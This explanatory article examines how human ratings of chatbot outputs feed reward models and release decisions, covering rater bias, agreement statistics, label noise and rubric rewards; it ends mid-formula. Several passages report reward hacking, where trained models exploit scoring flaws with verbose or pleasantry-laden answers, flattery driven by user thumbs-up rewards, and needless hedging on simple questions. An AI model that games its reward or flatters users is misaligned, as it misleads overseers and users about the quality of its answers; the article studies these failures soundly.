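# Human ratings of AI outputs in reward and release decisions, and the biases of raters

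## Ratings, raters and the decisions that rest on them

Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on people to judge the quality of a model's outputs. A computer can check a sum or run code, but it has no comparable test for advice, a summary or a consoling reply. The people who judge outputs, called raters, may be crowdworkers, contractors, domain experts, employees or ordinary users. Developers use their ratings to make two decisions. During training, developers decide which outputs to reward, usually with the help of a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how highly people would rate an output. Before launch, they decide whether to release the model, often by comparing its results with a release threshold, which is a score or finding that the model must reach or stay below.

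A model grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that scores AI outputs, often using the same written instructions a human rater would get. Developers commonly check its scores against human ones, so any bias in the human ratings also affects that check.

### One answer, judged three ways

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a model's answer to a user in distress. Late in a long conversation, the user wrote that aircraft were targeting them and stealing their thoughts, and begged to know how to make it stop. The model replied that no outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It offered five calming exercises, suggested talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor, gave the US crisis number, 988, and asked which part felt most frightening.

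With an absolute rating, a rater scores a single answer on a fixed scale, say 4 out of 5. The advantage is that the score records how good the rater thinks the answer is, but it depends on what the rater takes a 4 to mean. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 answers to simulated users with mental health problems on eight five-point scales. One scale, "boundaries", measured how clearly the model states its limits. One psychiatrist gave high marks on it only when the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer did not pose as therapy and pointed to professional help. OpenAI's answer points to professionals but never mentions that it comes from an AI, so the stricter psychiatrist would presumably have marked it down and the other would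 have passed it.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes how a single overall score combines several dimensions of quality into one number with no stated rationale. A 3 might mean a warm answer with a factual error or a correct answer in a cold tone. The scores are also not true quantities, so an answer scored 5 is not five times as good as an answer scored 1.

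In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees the answer beside another one, perhaps a terse reply that gives only the crisis number, and picks the better. Raters no longer need to share a scale, but their choices don't show how good either answer is, since both may be excellent or both dangerous, or how much better the chosen one is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the problem of the missing gap size with three prompts. On one, model A removes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units to the developer, and on the other two, model B is better by 0.2 units each. Model B wins two comparisons out of three, although model A is worth far more. They prove that no training method that uses only such wins and losses can always find the model the developer would prefer. They propose asking raters how much they would hypothetically pay for the improvement,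 which raters said took 6–10% longer.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge the same items both by pairwise comparison and on a 1–5 scale. The experts agreed more closely when comparing. Their Kendall's W, a measure of how closely several people's rankings match (1 is a perfect match), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons still produced closer agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. However, the items were 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each type of painting, so the size of the gap may not carry over to chatbot answers. The comparisons also ranked paintings only within each type. To put the paintings back on a common 1–5 scale, the researchers needed the ratings on which experts closely agreed.

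This suggests using both formats. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) propose using cheap thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to separate good candidates from bad, then comparisons to rank the good ones. So far they have tested the scheme only in simulation. The two formats can also produce different results. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores that raters gave to two answers side by side with scores for the same answers rated alone, and found them inconsistent in 58% of 500 cases. The paper attributes this to people attending to different qualities when they can see a rival answer.

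A rubric is a set of written criteria for each score, meant to fix what the scores mean before rating begins. VERA-MH is a rubric for chatbot conversations with users who may be suicidal. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, describe its five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it, guides the user to human care, converses supportively and keeps to the limits of an AI. Raters fill in a 30-item form, and the most severe item they tick on a dimension determines whether it is categorised as "Best Practice", "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" or "High Potential for Harm". A fourth category, "Not Relevant", covers conversations with no sign of suicide risk.

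The rating of OpenAI's answer still depends heavily on how the rater interprets the user's plea to make it stop. The answer includes no direct question about the user's safety. A rater who sees possible suicide risk in the plea would have to mark "High Potential for Harm" for failing to confirm the risk, at least on the published turn alone, while a rater who sees only delusion and fear would mark the same dimension "Not Relevant".

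Some rubrics produce a numerical score. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains how this works for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The grader adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, divides by the total of the positive points, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. For example, a hypothetical rubric might have positive criteria worth 8, 5 and 7 points and a penalty of 9 for affirming a delusion. An answer that meets the first two criteria scores 13/20, or 0.65. If it also affirms the delusion, it scores 4/20, or 0.20. An answer that earns only the penalty comes to −9/20, which is raised to 0, the same score as a blank answer.

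A bigger problem is what the rubric omits. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical evaluation, points out that an answer can score well by meeting the listed criteria and still contain serious errors that nobody listed. Specific criteria give the grader concrete facts to check but miss problems their writers didn't foresee. Broad criteria, such as "is the treatment appropriate?", cover more but depend more on the grader's own knowledge.

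### Who the raters are

Crowdworkers take short tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and earn more by working faster. Contractors work for annotation companies, which also hire doctors, lawyers or programmers for temporary projects. The developer's own employees know the product and may have a stake in how it scores. Users click thumbs up or down, or choose between two replies. They have no training and are judging answers to their own questions. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians for its 2025 work on distressed users. Some wrote ideal answers, and some rated the safety of model answers.

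Educational testing has faced the same problem for much longer in scoring essays. Testing companies keep very large pools of trained raters, many of whom make a career of it. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (Center for Assessment, 2020) describes the usual control. The company slips responses that experts have already scored into each rater's pile, then retrains raters whose scores differ too much from the experts', rescores their work or dismisses them. The wording of the scoring criteria also matters. In one case the paper cites, a score of 3 originally required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised version required a named concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind raised agreement by up to 30%.

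Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, argue that AI annotation often lacks these protections. The raters may be few, briefly trained and weakly motivated. Two or three unusual raters can shift the results of a small pool, while their effect mostly averages out in a large, well-trained one.

AI evaluators can borrow the testing industry's methods, so the contrast is not absolute. Bentley and colleagues trained six licensed clinicians on VERA-MH, had three of them rate each of 90 conversations, and checked agreement after every 30. All three clinicians chose the same category in 75% of judgements, and agreement between pairs, the more usual measure, was 83%. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports an earlier trial with 15 clinicians, in which the match rate between individual clinicians was 36% on the dimension it singles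 out as worst and 48% on the one it singles out as best. The conversations, rating categories and procedure all changed between the two trials, so the higher agreement cannot be attributed to training alone. The later study's authors and clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, which is a reason to want outside raters, though not evidence of bias.

### Noise, bias and differences in values

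Two raters may disagree for at least three reasons. The first is noise, as when a rater is tired, misreads a line or hesitates between a 3 and a 4. These errors fall in both directions, so averaging over more ratings reduces them. The second is bias, an error that goes in the same direction every time. Averaging more ratings from a biased rater gives a more precise figure, but the figure is still wrong. The third is that the raters want different things from a chatbot, even though they have read the answer correctly and applied their standards with care.

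Even qualified people's ratings contain considerable noise. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that human raters who compared difficult, high-quality answers often contradicted one another when the order of the pair changed. Their preferences also formed cycles, with A ranked above B, B above C and C above A. The experimenters showed the two orders to different people, though, so some of the noise may come from differences between raters rather than from individual raters being inconsistent.

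The short definitions of the biases that matter most in the following sections largely follow *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017), an overview from educational measurement.

- Leniency is a rater's tendency to score higher than the outputs deserve, or than other raters do; severity is the tendency to score lower. Eckes calls this effect the most pervasive and damaging.
- Central tendency is overuse of the middle of the scale. Good and bad outputs end up looking alike.
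- The halo effect occurs when an overall impression sets the scores on separate criteria, so that a warm answer also gets high marks for accuracy. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence and character turned out to correlate too closely to be believed.
- Favouritism means scoring an output by who made it, whom the score benefits or whether it agrees with the rater. An employee who marks up the company's own model is an example, and so is a user who marks up flattery.

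Bias is harder to tell from a difference in values than the definitions suggest. In Jafari and colleagues' study, one psychiatrist averaged 3.8 on the boundaries scale, while another averaged 2.1 and gave a "2" to 92% of all answers. The stricter psychiatrist was applying a consistent principle, that a chatbot which cannot know its user's circumstances must say plainly what it is, but this emerged only in interviews afterwards. The scores alone look like severity and a narrow use of the scale. Jafari and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement in their data comes from differences in values like this one, and that an average of the two psychiatrists' scores represents neither one's view.

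That conclusion seems right for the boundaries scale and less secure elsewhere. Only three psychiatrists rated the answers, and each rated every answer once, so the study cannot show how consistent each psychiatrist's ratings would be over time. The scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, which looks like a halo effect, although answers that could cause more severe harm may also be more likely to cause it. The paper also gives contradictory descriptions of which end of those two harm scales is worse, so averages over all eight scales are hard to interpret.

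Bentley and colleagues' clinicians agreed much better on a similar subject, probably in part because they had training and feedback. Jafari and colleagues had also deliberately chosen psychiatrists with different outlooks. But Bentley and colleagues' rubric had also decided some of the disputed questions in advance. Under VERA-MH, a chatbot that never reminds the user of its AI status is rated "Suboptimal", whatever the clinician thinks of such reminders. A detailed rubric can produce agreement by letting its writers, rather than the raters, choose the values. A developer may want that, but the resulting agreement is not evidence that the profession shares those values. Even with the rubric, in more than a quarter of the disagreements between two clinicians, one had chosen "Best Practice" and the other "High Potential for Harm".

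### What agreement statistics measure

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it can be inflated because raters sometimes agree by chance. OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. If two raters each labeled 80% of answers desirable at random, they would still agree 68% of the time. OpenAI did not give the share of desirable answers alongside that range, so readers cannot work out how far the clinicians' agreement exceeded chance.

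Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. A constant gap between the two raters does not affect it, as these invented scores for six answers show.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Answer 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Rater Y | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.67 |

The correlation is a perfect 1.0. Percent agreement is zero, and Rater Y is a full point more severe on every answer.

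Quadratic weighted kappa falls between the two. It compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. It weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the table, it is 0.71.

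On real data, kappa can be much lower than percent agreement. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed ratings of machine-written news summaries that OpenAI had collected on a seven-point scale. On factual accuracy, pairs of raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time, but kappa was 0.50. Most raters gave a large share of the summaries a 7, so chance alone would have produced many matches. The low kappa could mean that the raters failed to tell summaries apart, or that most summaries were accurate.

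None of these figures measures whether the raters are right. Two equally lenient raters can agree closely while both scoring too high. Eckes warns that high agreement can go together with low accuracy. Detecting this requires either outside benchmark scores or a statistical model of the individual raters, such as the many-facet Rasch model, which separates an output's quality from its rater's severity.

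### The same scores in two decisions

Rater Y's extra severity affects training and release differently. Training depends mainly on how outputs rank against each other. If X and Y both rate all six answers, they rank them in the same order, and the same answers earn the reward. But if they divide the work, the ranking can be distorted. Suppose X scores answer 3 and Y scores answer 4. Both answers get a score of 3, so they are tied in the training data, although both raters think answer 4 is better.

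A release decision depends on the absolute level of the ratings, so a constant gap between raters does harm even if every rater scores every answer. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) treats expert ratings of 1–2 as inadequate and 3–5 as adequate, and describes that line as the minimum for use with real patients. Rater X's scores put one of the six answers in the table below that line, while Rater Y's put three below it.

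Comparing a new model with an older one avoids the gap but measures only relative improvement. OpenAI's clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, on a set of deliberately difficult conversations. If the same clinicians judged both models by the same standard, their severity affects that percentage much less than it would a raw count. But the percentage alone doesn't show how many undesired answers remained, which evaluators must know to apply a release threshold.

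## From human ratings to a training reward

The usual method for turning human judgements into a reward developed through work on summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied much the same method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have since changed or replaced several parts of the method, but the two papers explain each step from rating to reward and measure some of the ways the method goes wrong.

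### The pipeline

The developer starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate human-written answers, gives it a prompt and samples several outputs. In the summary work, raters saw two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine answers, because one ranking yields many comparisons, from six pairs for four answers to 36 for nine. These comparisons are not independent, since a rater who misreads one of nine answers can get eight comparisons wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted the training examples too closely to generalise well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together.

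The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The developer trains it to give higher numbers to the answers raters preferred. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues used rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater reads these answers. The reward model bases all its scores on a limited set of earlier human judgements, so the errors in those judgements carry over into the scores.

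The method worked well on summaries. Raters preferred summaries from a small model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

### How choices become numbers

Raters supply choices, while training needs numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians, connects the two. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

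P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. If it is higher by 2, the prediction is 88%.

To fit the rewards, the developer minimises the log loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

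If the reward model scores the rater's preferred answer 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the preferred answer scores 2 points below, it is 2.13. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, and correcting them changes the reward model the most. If 80% of raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) equals 0.8, which means a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

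Comparisons don't record how much better one answer is, so the gap between two answers' rewards reflects only how consistently raters choose one over the other. But developers rarely have many votes on the same pair. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater each, so the reward model had to estimate the rate of agreement from similar pairs.

### Leniency cancels in comparisons but not in pooled scores

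Suppose a rater's impression of an answer is its quality, q, plus a constant leniency, b. When the same rater compares two answers, the constant disappears:

(q_A + b) − (q_B + b) = q_A − q_B.

When raters must choose between two answers, a lenient rater and a severe one make the same choice. Central tendency has no direct effect either, since there is no middle option.

The reward has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every reward leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

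The constants no longer cancel when different raters give absolute ratings. Suppose one answer deserves a 4 and goes to a rater who adds 1, while a better answer deserves a 5 and goes to a rater who subtracts 1. The recorded scores are 5 and 4, and a reward model trained on them learns to score the worse answer higher. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the same problem in comparing whole models, where two equally good models receive different ratings because one had harsher raters.

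The effect of differences in raters' severity depends on which answers each rater scores. If the developer assigns answers to raters at random, these differences behave like noise, and a reward model trained on enough ratings will mostly average them out. But if one severe contractor rates all the answers from a particular model, the reward model may learn to mark down that model's style.

User ratings have offsets of this kind because users choose their own tasks. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots already in use, reports that the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down varied greatly between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict the reactions fairly well by identifying the task, without learning which of two replies to the same request was better.

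Some training algorithms also remove an offset shared by all attempts at the same problem. When the language model in *GLM-5* (2026) trains on tasks such as coding and search, it makes several attempts at each problem, and the algorithm subtracts their mean reward from each attempt's reward. If the scoring system gives every attempt an extra point, the subtraction removes it. The subtraction cannot correct the reversed scores above, because those two answers to the same prompt had different offsets.

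### Random errors shrink the reward

Now suppose raters sometimes pick the wrong answer by accident, and that this happens in 20% of comparisons, whichever answer is better. If 80% of raters truly prefer A, the recorded share is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The first term covers raters who prefer A and record it correctly, and the second covers raters who prefer B but record A by mistake. The reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still has the higher reward. More generally, if a share e of labels flip, the gap between the recorded preference and 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The preferred output therefore keeps the higher reward as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

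The reward gap shrinks most where raters are closest to unanimous:

| True preference for A | Recorded with 20% flips | True reward gap | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If 20% of ratings are flipped, the recorded preference for an answer cannot exceed 80%, however obvious the choice. A near-unanimous judgement, such as that an answer is dangerous, then produces a reward gap less than twice that of a four-to-one judgement, when it should be more than three times as large. The smaller gap is easier to outweigh when the developer adds other rewards or penalties to the learned reward.

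An error rate of 20% is plausible. If every pair had one right answer and each rater independently missed it 20% of the time, two raters would agree on 68% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed on 66.9% of pairs when comparing summaries of news articles, and the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed on 72.6%. But some of that disagreement surely came from differences in values, so the error rate was probably lower.

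Raters make more mistakes on long or technical answers, where the better choice is harder to see. The reward model then learns smaller gaps between better and worse answers on difficult subjects than on easy ones. If raters consistently miss one kind of error, their mistakes are no longer random.

### A consistent liking grows in training

Suppose answer A is better than B by 0.4 on the reward scale, but raters add 0.9 to B for a feature unrelated to quality, such as extra length. B then leads by 0.5, and raters choose it 62% of the time.

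Training then enlarges the preference. The amount depends on a penalty that Stiennon and colleagues, and later Ouyang and colleagues, included to keep the language model close to its starting point. The full reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)],

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities of that answer before and during training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the new model's answers, the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the old one. If the new model is ten times as likely to give an answer as the old one was, the penalty is 2.3β.

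If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the odds of A against B become

new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

In the simplest case, A and B are the only possible answers and start out equally likely. With a β of 0.25, B's lead of 0.5 multiplies its odds by e², or 7.4, so the trained model gives B 88% of the time. With a β of 0.1, it gives B more than 99% of the time, even though B is the worse answer and the raters only mildly preferred it.

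Purely random errors weaken the preference for the better answer but don't reverse it. For the 80% preference with a β of 0.25, the odds in favor of A are 256 to 1 without label noise and 20 to 1 with it. The developer can recover some of the lost strength by lowering β, but that also strengthens any consistent preference in the data.

Stiennon and colleagues measured a reward model's bias toward longer summaries. They had raters make small edits that improved summaries, then tested whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. It did so for 82.8% of the edits, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit also made the summary shorter, people chose the improved version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%, so the model favored length more strongly than the raters did.

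The trained summarisers learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the rate at which raters preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only by imitation.

Raters' preferences can also come from the developer's instructions. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. For example, it said there was no way to accurately predict what would happen if someone fired a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one can know, but they did not test that explanation. The same process can strengthen a preference for agreeable or confident answers.

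The raters were also told to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers therefore trained the reward model on a different standard than the one they used to judge the result.

### What happens to minority judgements

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A, 30% prefer B, and nobody has made a mistake. The Bradley-Terry reward gap between the answers is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If these are the only two answers and they start out equally likely, training with a β of 1 would make the model give A 70% of the time, matching the raters. With a β of 0.25, it would give A 97% of the time and B only 3%, although 30% of raters prefer B.

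Developers sometimes collect three votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This works well against slips. If each rater errs 20% of the time, the majority of three errs about 10% of the time. But when raters disagree because their values differ, majority voting removes part of the minority's view before training begins. Three raters drawn at random from the 70/30 population produce a majority for A 78% of the time, which raises the reward gap from 0.85 to 1.29. With a β of 0.25, the model then gives the minority's answer in fewer than one case in a hundred.

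Averaging absolute ratings can favor a different output than a majority vote would. Suppose seven raters give output A a 4 and output B a 3, while three others find A demeaning and give it a 1 and B a 5. Most raters prefer A, but B has the higher average, 3.6 against 3.1. An average can reflect the strength of an objection, which a vote ignores. But it also gives more influence to raters who use the ends of the scale freely, and almost none to those who rate nearly everything near the middle (central tendency), however strongly they feel.

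Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data have only one rater, so nobody can see where raters disagree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the average preference may be the wrong target. They suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when the text mainly affects that group.

They also tested how well a reward model predicts the choices of raters left out of its training data. They divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the raters in their training data 72.4% of the time and the omitted group's choices 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the groups had similar preferences on the whole. It is weak evidence about anyone else, since the raters were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. A minority with different preferences, if spread evenly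 over the five groups, would also lower both figures without widening the difference.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those that raters judged. As training changes the language model, its outputs become less like the rated ones, and some receive high rewards that no rater would endorse. Over-optimisation occurs when a higher predicted reward comes with worse outputs. Reward hacking, a closely related term, refers to a model getting reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

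Stiennon and colleagues measured in 2020 how optimising against a reward model affects the quality of summaries. They trained summarisers against an early reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some stayed near the starting model and others moved far from it, and asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

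They saw the same pattern, in a worse form, with ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. When they generated several summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the reward model. ROUGE matched raters' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained with human feedback. Reward models matched raters' choices on the latter summaries 62% of the time.

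These were small models on a single task, so the point at which quality began to fall doesn't carry over to current systems. To counter the decline, the researchers used the penalty and also collected fresh comparisons on the newer model's outputs to retrain the reward model. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so more labels of the same kind would have helped slowly.

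Developers still report reward hacking. *GLM-5* combines fixed rules with two kinds of learned scorer. Outcome reward models, which output a number directly, give steady scores but are more open to reward hacking. Generative reward models, which write out an evaluation, are harder to exploit but less consistent. The developers also found that optimising on model-written text alone led to verbose, formulaic answers, so they added answers written by human experts as examples of style, which requires no human ratings.

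### User feedback as a reward

Thumbs and emoji reactions are far cheaper than contractors' comparisons and come from the product's users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether users of Meta's assistant will give a reply a "Love" reaction. The researchers chose this reaction partly because, of the three they studied, it had the strongest positive correlation with users remaining active in the second week. Thumbs up had a weaker positive correlation. A share of thumbs up ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, while the same increase for thumbs down was associated with 7% lower odds.

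These correlations don't show that better replies made people stay, since people who already like the assistant may react more and return more often. Staying is a commercial goal as well as a sign of satisfaction. The paper notes that users tend to give Love reactions to encouraging and positive replies, so a reward based on them will favour encouragement whether or not the user needs it.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports a failed attempt to train directly on user signals. Its models predicting thumbs up and whether a user would continue the conversation correlated well with the reward model built from preference comparisons and showed similar win rates between chatbot versions, but they were open to reward hacking in training. Users seldom gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question but did reward the final answer, so the thumbs model favoured long answers over questions. Many thumbs came at the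 end of a conversation, along with thanks and good wishes, so pleasantries scored well. The models also gave too much weight to signs that the user had been happy with earlier replies, and too little to the latest reply.

The team kept the signals only to help select training examples. The chatbot generates several replies, and the user models' scores contribute to the ranking that determines which ones the team keeps. This probably limits the damage, since the team can select only from replies the chatbot already produces. The experience also shows that a score can correlate well with human preferences and still be unsafe as a reward, because the correlation was measured on ordinary outputs and training pushes the chatbot toward unusual ones.

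Developers usually combine user feedback with other rewards, so the relative weights matter. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists rewards for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's guidelines and liked by users. OpenAI believes the changes in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

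### Rubrics as rewards

For mathematics and code, developers can often avoid human ratings by checking the answer or running tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that these verifiable rewards require a correct answer to check against. For other tasks, many developers now have a model grade each response using a rubric written for that prompt, and use the score as the reward.

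Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a formula similar to HealthBench's:

reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which were worded positively, such as "the response avoids misinformation", had a weight of 0.9.

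In a rubric with one criterion of each kind, an answer that contains misinformation but meets the other three criteria scores 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. An answer that is free of misinformation but misses the important and optional criteria scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. The answer with misinformation scores higher, which may not be what the developer wants. The researchers found fixed weights brittle, and got their best results by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10.

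They compared several rewards by training the same small model on medical questions, then testing it on 1,000 others from HealthBench:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader's direct 1–10 score | 23.9% |
| 1–10 score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

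The rubric without a reference answer barely beat the reference answer without a rubric, and the combination did best. This suggests that expert knowledge mattered at least as much as the checklist format, and that a language model can write a usable rubric when it has a good answer to work from.

The size of the gains is less certain. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the HealthBench answers afterwards, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that grader scores highly. On multiple-choice science questions, where scores depend much less on the grader's judgment, the best rubric method beat direct scores by a relative 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

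*DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to research questions and write long answers, which a grader scores 0, 0.5 or 1 on each weighted criterion. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) has a language model write the criteria and instructs it to avoid any that an answer could satisfy through templates, keyword stuffing or excessive length. This instruction doesn't guarantee that the criteria will resist those tricks.

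Others keep a verifiable reward as a safeguard. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a digital environment will respond to an AI agent's actions. A grader scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and for some of the data a program checks whether the prediction is correct. The developers combine the rubric scores and program checks at a ratio of 9 to 1, and say the checks reduce reward hacking. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites work in which combining rubrics with verifiable rewards worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can help even when the final answer can be checked, because they can penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right result.

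When raters compare outputs, one person's mistake affects only a few comparisons, and other raters' judgements dilute it. But if an expert leaves something out of a rubric or reference answer, or writes a personal preference into it, that affects the scoring of every answer the model gives to that prompt in training. The expert's preferences can therefore do more harm than a rater's, though leniency matters less because the expert isn't scoring anything.

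Some developers say they now need few human labels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training models on hard-to-verify tasks without a conventional reward model. The language model grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its writing. DeepSeek says this makes scoring highly robust and requires only a minimal set of varied human annotations, but gives no measurements alongside the claim. If the model learns a wrong standard for good answers, both its writing and its grading could suffer. The human annotations are then one of the few outside checks, and each rater's errors matter more when there are fewer annotations.

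Some newer reward models also use variants of the Bradley-Terry approach. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a generative reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference. Its developers trained the reward model on preference pairs with a loss similar to the one above, and added a penalty to stop answers from growing too long.

Human comparisons can also determine what a rubric contains. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a language model to write rubrics for research reports. Part of the model's reward depends on whether its rubric gives a higher score to the report that human raters preferred than to the one they rejected. If length swayed those raters, a criterion that favours long reports would help the model earn its reward, and the raters' bias would become an explicit standard of quality in the rubric.

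## From human ratings to a release decision

Developers have four main ways to turn human judgements into a release decision. They can set a minimum score for the new model's outputs, or compare the new model with the one already in use. They can ask experts or staff whether the model has reached a defined level of danger. Managers can also weigh all the evidence without a formula.

| Route | What people judge | Who judges | How the developer combines the judgements | Who may overrule the result |
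|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on ratings | A sample of the new model's outputs | Contractors or experts | Share of acceptable outputs, or an average score, against a fixed number | Whoever can waive or change the rule |
| Comparison with the previous model | Outputs of both models | Contractors, experts or users | Win rate, or the difference between two scores | Managers, who may accept a loss on one measure for a gain on another |
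| Expert or staff verdict | Whether the model can do something dangerous | Specialists or employees | Discussion or a count of opinions, against a written definition | Senior managers or a safety committee |
| Managers' decision | All the evidence | Managers | No fixed formula | More senior managers or the board |

Most releases mix these routes, so it matters which results can block a launch and which only inform the decision. OpenAI said in May 2025 that the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and that it used tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

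### A threshold and its sampling error

Suppose a developer will release a model only if at least 95% of its outputs are acceptable. The developer draws 200 prompts at random from real use, and raters mark each output acceptable or unacceptable. They mark 194 outputs, or 97%, as acceptable, which looks comfortably above the 95% threshold.

But the rule concerns everything the model will write, and the raters have seen only 200 answers. Another 200 would give a somewhat different percentage. The Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages near 0 or 100, gives a range of true shares that are compatible with the sample:

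(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

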